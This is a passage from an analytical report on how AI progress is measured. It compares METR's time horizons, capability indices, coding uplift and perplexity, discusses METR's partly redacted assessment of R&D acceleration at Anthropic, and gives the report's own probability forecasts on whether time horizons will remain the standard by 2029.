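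Toby Ord reads the same index differently, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version still gave about 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but readers can't use the redacted evidence to judge between 1.4 and 2.

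The argument about equal units also applies to AECI. If its points became easier to gain after October 2025, the index would show a speed-up that never happened. Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

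Time horizons offer a rough check on whether the whole industry sped up as much as Anthropic. On TH1.1, the best horizon had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. If progress across the industry had since become 1.9 times as fast, the doubling time should have fallen to about 47 days, but on METR's newest tasks it was about 110 days. The two suites differ, but the comparison suggests that the industry as a whole did not match Anthropic's speed-up. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's gain also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less to the tests than its rivals did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by the result.

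Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, though their analysis doesn't determine AI's share. Their finding fits poorly with METR's estimate of 80%, and the published evidence isn't detailed enough to resolve the difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. It also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing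 that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

The redactions affect METR's forecast as well as its estimate. METR saw no major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its final view. Without the underlying figures, outsiders can't tell what new information might change that view again.

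A small difference in the estimate could also have practical consequences. Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and planned to strengthen security and monitoring before reaching it. Its August risk report put the speed-up below 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An index with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether a company is just above or just below 2. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

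### Independence, comparability and forecasts

Outsiders can check a public index much more easily than a company's records. Anyone with the benchmark scores can refit ECI with a different curve or leave out a suspicious benchmark, though developers can still influence the result by training their models on problems similar to those in the benchmarks. When OpenAI and Google report on real work, they choose which records to publish, how to estimate human time and what counts as success.

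An outside evaluator improves on this, even with redactions. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens. It needs their cooperation for future studies, which gives the companies some influence. If several evaluators had access to the same records, the public would depend less on one organisation's judgement.

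An index is also better for comparing companies, because their models can take the same tests. OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes and Google's of nine don't show that OpenAI's agents are better, because the companies may give their agents different work or estimate human time differently, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. Shared definitions would make such records more comparable. OpenAI has taken a step towards this by sorting its agents' work with a public classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

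ECI is a longer series than any company's records, and it can continue after individual benchmarks saturate, but forecasters can't use it alone to predict when an agent will manage a month-long project. OpenAI's records cover the right kind of work, but they span only ten months and the tasks keep changing. Forecasters could combine the two by extending the trend in ECI, converting it into hours, and shortening the result by the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons at work. They would need to re-estimate that gap regularly, ideally by having each new model attempt the same sample of real tasks, so that they don't mistake a change in what researchers delegate for a change in what agents can do.

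## Will time horizons still be the standard in 2029, and what evidence would change the forecast?

METR will probably still publish time horizons at the end of 2027. By the end of 2029, though, it is more likely than not that people will cite another measure of AI progress more often than time horizons. The main threat to time horizons is the cost of timing people on tasks that take months. People will probably keep measuring AI capability in hours of human work after they stop using METR's chart, because companies and other researchers already use that unit without METR's tasks.

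Few people have directly predicted the measure's future. In April 2026 Lee wrote that the chart "might be obsolete soon", but gave no date or probability. METR published it again seven months later, with harder tasks. Whether Lee was right depends on what counts as obsolete, so a forecast needs checkable claims.

### Five statements to check

Anyone could check these statements on 31 December 2027 and again on 31 December 2029:

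- METR has published a 50% time horizon, with both a lower and an upper limit, for at least one leading model released in the previous six months.
- At least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI give a METR time horizon in the report on their newest leading model.
- At least three of those five companies publish results on how well AI does tasks that take people a stated number of hours, using any set of tasks.
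- The AI Futures Project's latest forecast relies on time horizons more than on any other input.
- Over the last three months of the year, news articles and research papers mention some other single measure of AI progress more often than METR's time horizon.

The upper limit matters because METR can still publish numbers from a task suite that is saturated. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview would not count, because it has no upper limit.

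Requiring developers to cite METR's time horizons is a stricter test than requiring them to measure capability in hours, partly because of timing. METR publishes a model's time horizon after the model becomes public, while developers usually write their reports for release day. A developer can cite METR's figure for its new model only if METR tests the model early and agrees to publish by release day.

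### Suites end sooner than units

Two of METR's task suites have already run out, the second much faster than the first.

| Suite | Introduced | Sign that it was running out | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | March 2025 | In January 2026, METR's Kwa wrote that it lacked tasks of more than two hours for future models | About 10 months |
| TH1.1 | 29 January 2026 | On 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable | 99 days |
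| TH2 | 20 November 2026 | None yet | – |

TH1.1 lasted about a third as long as the original suite, although it had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. METR then took 196 days to publish results on TH2. At the latest growth rate, the longest time horizon would have doubled almost twice in that time.

The unit remained in use through both changes and has also spread to tasks that METR did not build. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies it to 43 benchmarks, with models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of roughly three minutes, and horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. These horizons are far shorter than METR's. They use the same definition but address a different safety question, which is how much a model can work out without leaving a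 written record.

AI companies also use human working time as a unit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind group their employees' tasks by the hours a person would need to do them. According to METR, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 compares the model's scores on AI research tasks with those people reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. None of this work depends on METR's task suite.

If benchmark makers routinely recorded how long people took on each task, how skilled they were and what their time cost, analysts could pool many benchmarks on one scale. The unit could then depend even less on the survival of any one suite. But analysts would have to correct for differences in how the makers chose and timed their workers.

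Changing task suites weakens the trend. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original tasks. METR says some older models were no longer publicly available, some needed large changes to the software that runs them, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but each change of suite requires enough models with results on both suites, and companies keep withdrawing old models.

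Moore's law is an imperfect precedent for time horizons, although *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that it held up for more than 50 years. Engineers can count the components on a new chip without knowing anything about older chips, whereas METR has to time people on new tasks, which gets more expensive as the trend continues.

### How long new tasks will last

A simple formula estimates how long a suite can keep measuring the best models:

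months of headroom = doubling time × log₂(longest reliable horizon ÷ current horizon)

The longest horizon a suite can measure reliably is shorter than its longest task. TH1.1 had tasks of up to 30 hours, but METR trusted its horizons only up to 16 hours. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and a new suite is reliable up to a 167-hour working month. The model's horizon would have to grow about 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings, to reach that limit. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 12 months.

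The formula would have worked fairly well for TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 1.6 doublings short of 16 hours. That gives 4.6 months at METR's 89-day doubling time, or 6.3 months at four months per doubling. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and METR issued its warning between five and six months later, in May 2026. The count has to start from the model's release, because two of those months had already passed when METR published the suite.

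TH2 starts from a higher point, since Faisal reports that the best models can already do tasks that take about a working week. If TH2 is reliable up to a working month, time horizons can double 2.1 more times before they reach its limit. At the current pace, that would take seven and a half months, so models would reach the limit by summer 2027. Making every task twice as long would add only one more doubling, or 3.6 months.

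*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written before METR had published a result for Mythos, calls for tasks of between 16 hours and five days. If that means five working days, the best models would already be at the upper end of such a suite. The post also criticizes METR for not testing Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the programs through which many engineers use the models. It credits those programs, more than better models, with much of the practical improvement during 2025. If that pattern continues, fewer people could follow time horizons even while METR has enough long tasks.

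The growth rate has a huge effect on what METR will need by 2029. These projections start from 40 hours in November 2026:

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 490 hours, or about three working months | 145 hours, or just under one working month |
| End of 2029 | 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years | 1,560 hours, or about nine working months |

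The slower rate is close to METR's long-run trend. When METR extended that trend in 2025, it expected a one-month horizon in 2030. At the faster rate, models would reach that horizon in mid-2027.

Growth in time horizons may slow. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that put annual growth at about tenfold, predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power that they spend on reinforcement learning, and that this share can't keep growing for long. The TH2 results show no slowdown yet. A deliberate slowdown is also possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

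Even with unlimited money, METR would be limited by how long people take to finish the tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, then once the best horizon exceeds 3.6 months of full-time work, or about 600 hours, a person needs more time to finish one task than models need to double their horizon. METR would then have to start timing people before it knew which model it would be testing. Starting from 40 hours, horizons would reach that threshold in early 2028. If they double every seven months instead, the threshold is about 1,170 hours, and models would reach it in autumn 2029.

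Timing eight people on each of five 490-hour tasks would also be expensive. It would take 19,600 hours, nearly eight times the human work behind METR's original suite, and cost $2.9 million at $150 an hour. METR could pay for this with enough support from donors, but it could not repeat it after every few doublings of the time horizon.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. All the tasks in METR's early suites were self-contained, while people usually do month-long projects with colleagues. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without feedback. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involve ongoing interaction with a person. To measure horizons that long, METR would have to define what they mean as well as find the tasks.

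### What forecasters and companies rely on now

The AI Futures Project moved away from time horizons during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. The update forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

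Part of that change came from new measurements and part from a new judgement about what they meant. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. A one-year 80% horizon is 10.7 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, so at a constant pace this revision alone brings it 16 months closer. He also came to think that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, a judgement that no task suite could test. That takes another six months off the forecast.

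By August, this weakness had led the group to look for other inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed about whether each doubling would come faster than the last, which has a large effect on the forecast. They therefore used three anchors, or ways of estimating how far models are from the target:

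- The time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
- Coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.
- The revenue of AI companies.

Coding uplift became their preferred measure. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extend that trend until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. An AI that doesn't help gives an uplift of one, so subtracting one makes the scale start at zero. As an invented example, suppose uplift is now 1.5, the target is five, and uplift minus one doubles every six months. That difference has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months.

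Uplift is closer to what the group wants to forecast, but it is much harder to measure well. Developers misjudge their own speed, and many now refuse to work without AI for an experiment. Revenue is easier to observe, especially once companies go public, but it also depends on prices and competition. The group's new anchor is therefore more relevant than the old one but somewhat less reliable.

Their next forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), started from yet another number, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They calculated that a pace 1.7 times the historical rate puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them then expected an AI that could replace a company's entire research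 staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

The analysis was published quickly, with a warning about possible modelling errors. The speed-up it uses as an input is also very uncertain. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI-driven pace of 1.2 to 2.4 if the 80% share is right.

Time horizons lead to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same scenario. Naam writes that *AI 2027* predicted models would by now be doing tasks that take months. On TH2, the best models manage tasks of about a week. Both readings could be correct, since AI might speed up research by doing thousands of short jobs without being able to do a long one. Forecasters will reach very different conclusions about whether the scenario is ahead of or behind schedule, depending on which measure they use as their main input.

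Capability indices have become more common for similar reasons. METR relied partly on one at Anthropic. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI tracks its own version of ECI. The best models have gained 16.4 points a year on that version since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's own index since late 2024. By the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon, those rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, compared with 3.6 months from TH2.

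This close agreement makes it easier to switch measures, since forecasts of the pace would hardly change. It does not prove that either scale is sound, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured, so the two scales aren't independent.

Another advantage of an index is that companies can calculate it for models they have not released. METR's public chart covers only public models. The newsletter writer Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. If the gap between internal and public models grows, the chart will show progress late, and people who want early warning will use other measures.

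OpenAI has also proposed a measure that needs no human workers. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track and pace progress. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

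Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and does not run out of hard tasks as a task suite does. But it depends on the text and on how the model divides that text into tokens, so outsiders can compare companies only if they all use the same text and the results are corrected for differences in tokenization. It also does not capture the gains from training after pretraining, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding. Regulators could use it to help monitor one company's progress, but an employer could not use it to learn what a model can do.

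### A test that could settle the choice

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing which task measure best predicts results that it has not seen. One formula can cover the main candidates:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t) − βm − γ·g(log₂ n)

Here p is a model's chance of success and a is its ability. The task takes a person time t, has messiness score m and requires n actions. The functions f and g are curves that can bend but never fall, so neither hours nor actions gain an advantage from the shape of the formula. Setting some of the weights b, β and γ to zero gives four versions:

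- Length alone, with β and γ at zero.
- Length plus messiness, with γ at zero.
- Action count alone, with b and β at zero.
- All three together.

The tasks must vary independently in length, messiness and number of actions. If every long task is also messy and requires many actions, researchers can't tell which feature makes the tasks hard. A reasonable design would use three lengths (one, four and 16 hours), two levels of messiness and two levels of action count. Ten unrelated tasks for each of the 12 combinations would make 120. With four people attempting each task, the human work would take 3,360 hours and cost about $500,000. That is a third more hours than METR spent on human attempts for its original suite, but far fewer than month-long tasks would require.

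Human raters should score messiness without seeing any model's results, and at least two people should independently write the solutions used to count actions. The researchers should also publish their rules for choosing a winner before they run the models. Otherwise they could try many definitions of an action or a messy feature and report whichever worked best.

They would then make two kinds of prediction. To predict results on unseen tasks, they would fit each version on most of the tasks and test it on the rest, as Nguyen and Fithian did with families of tasks. To predict results for later models, they would estimate f, g and the three weights from models released before a certain date and keep them fixed. When a new model came out, they would estimate its ability a from its results on half of the tasks, then use each version to predict its results on the other half. The second test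 matters more for forecasting, because a measure that works only for the models used to build it can't help predict the next generation.

The predictions can be judged with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the true probability. The logarithmic score, one such rule, penalises a prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If a version gives a model an 80% chance of success, the penalty is 0.22 if the model succeeds and 1.61 if it fails.

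Suppose a model solves 80% of clean two-hour tasks and 40% of messy ones. A formula based only on length would predict 60% for both, for an average penalty of 0.673. A formula that also includes messiness would predict 80% and 40%, for an average penalty of 0.587.

In that example, where messiness lowers success by 40 points, the test needs about 84 independent tasks for the difference in scores to reach twice its standard error. If messiness lowers success by 20 points, the test needs about 370. The 120-task design could therefore detect a large effect of messiness but could easily miss a moderate one.

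An earlier attempt shows how this can happen. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for kinds of work on which AI is unusually strong, using features of METR's tasks that its author specified in advance. Only one feature, whether known approaches are enough to complete a task, gave a significant result, and it was barely significant and on only one of the metrics. The author still believes that AI's abilities are very uneven, but suspects that METR's tasks are too similar to show it, since most are software tasks that a program can score. Repeating the analysis on TH1.1 would probably be just as inconclusive.

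Comparing cost with time requires one more step, because money not only describes the task but also affects what the agent can do. The researchers would run each model with budgets of, for example, 1%, 10% and 100% of what a person would cost. For a 16-hour task at $150 an hour, the budgets would be $24, $240 and $2,400. If results level off at the lowest budget, little is lost by measuring tasks in hours and ignoring cost.

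These are the results that should change what METR or forecasters use:

| Result | Measure it would favour |
|---|---|
| Length alone predicts individual tasks as well as the fuller formulas do, but the average changes with the mix of fields | Time horizons, with tasks reweighted |
| Messiness improves predictions on unseen tasks and later models, and its effect stays constant | Time horizons at two or more levels of messiness |
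| The effect of messiness grows with each generation of models | A messiness model with a separate trend for messy work |
| Action counts beat length on unseen tasks and later models, and independent solutions give similar counts | Action counts |
| Success keeps rising with the budget, or the ranking of models changes with it | Time horizons at a stated cost, or the expenditure horizon |
| Every version fails on whole fields of work | Separate horizons for each field, or a capability index |
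| Experts' estimates for week-long tasks are wrong by a factor of more than two, and the error grows with length | A capability index, with hours only where people have done the tasks |

Several of these results could appear together. For example, messiness might matter a great deal while success also keeps rising with the budget, and METR would then have good reason to report both. The case for action counts would be the hardest to make, because they would have to predict AI success on new tasks better than human time does, and different people would have to count a task's actions in roughly the same way.

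### How likely is each outcome?

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on judgement about METR's record, the projected growth in time horizons and the recent behaviour of companies and forecasters.

| Statement | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| METR has published a time horizon with both limits for a recent leading model | 65–85% | 25–45% |
| At least three of the five developers cite a METR time horizon | 10–25% | 5–15% |
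| At least three of them publish results by human working time | 60–80% | 45–70% |
| The AI Futures Project relies mainly on time horizons | 10–25% | 5–15% |
| Another single measure gets more mentions | 35–55% | 60–80% |

The estimate for METR's own publications depends mostly on the growth rate. For 2027, suppose there is a 70% chance that growth stays near its current pace, and that METR's chance of keeping up is 70% if it does and 90% if growth slows. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90%, or 76%. For 2029, suppose that fast and slow growth are equally likely, and that METR's chance is 15% if growth is fast and 55% if it is slow. The overall chance falls to 35%.

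METR could do better than these odds by relying on experts' estimates for tasks that nobody has timed, as it mostly did for TH2. Its reported horizons would still have an upper limit, but the true uncertainty would be much larger. METR could also lose interest in the measure before it runs out of tasks, since the MCI method that Kinniment and colleagues describe is a possible successor.

Developers have little reason to wait for METR's figures when they can publish their own. *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed over their time-horizon scores, which keeps the estimate from being lower. Publishing results by human working time is much more likely, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do it and Anthropic does something close. OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. If a government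 adopted such a requirement and copied OpenAI's format, hours of human work could become an official unit even if METR's chart were not used.

The AI Futures Project has little reason to return to time horizons as its main input. It mainly objected that nobody knows what horizon full automation requires, and testing AI on longer tasks won't settle that. It could change its mind if surveys and company records prove much less reliable than they now seem. Other forecasters may be slower to move away from time horizons. METR says one of its researchers published a simplified version of the group's model in early 2026, and people who want a simple public input still have few better options than time horizons.

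Time horizons start with a large advantage in public attention. *How do you measure an AI boom?* quotes Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani as saying that they had reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley. Writers who cite other measures may be split between ECI, companies' own indices and estimates of uplift, so a rival could be better for many purposes and still get fewer mentions. By 2029, however, the time-horizon chart may have gone a year or more without a reliable new point, and the alternatives will have had three more years to become familiar.

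The evidence most likely to improve these forecasts before the end of 2027 would be measured human times for several tasks of 40 hours or more. If experts' time estimates turn out to be within a factor of two of the measured times, METR can use such estimates for longer tasks with more confidence, and its chance of still publishing a sound horizon in 2029 would rise to perhaps 50%. If the estimates are badly wrong, the 3.6-month doubling time would also be in doubt, and forecasters would have a strong reason to prefer an index.

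Time horizons would also be more likely to remain the standard if their doubling time stayed above seven months for a year, because METR would have time to build and check each new set of tasks. Continued growth at the present rate would make this less likely, and a gap like that of summer 2026 would probably open again before the end of 2027. If METR then took more than six months to fill it, or filled it with an index instead of a measurement in hours, the chance that another measure overtakes time horizons by 2029 would rise to about 90%.
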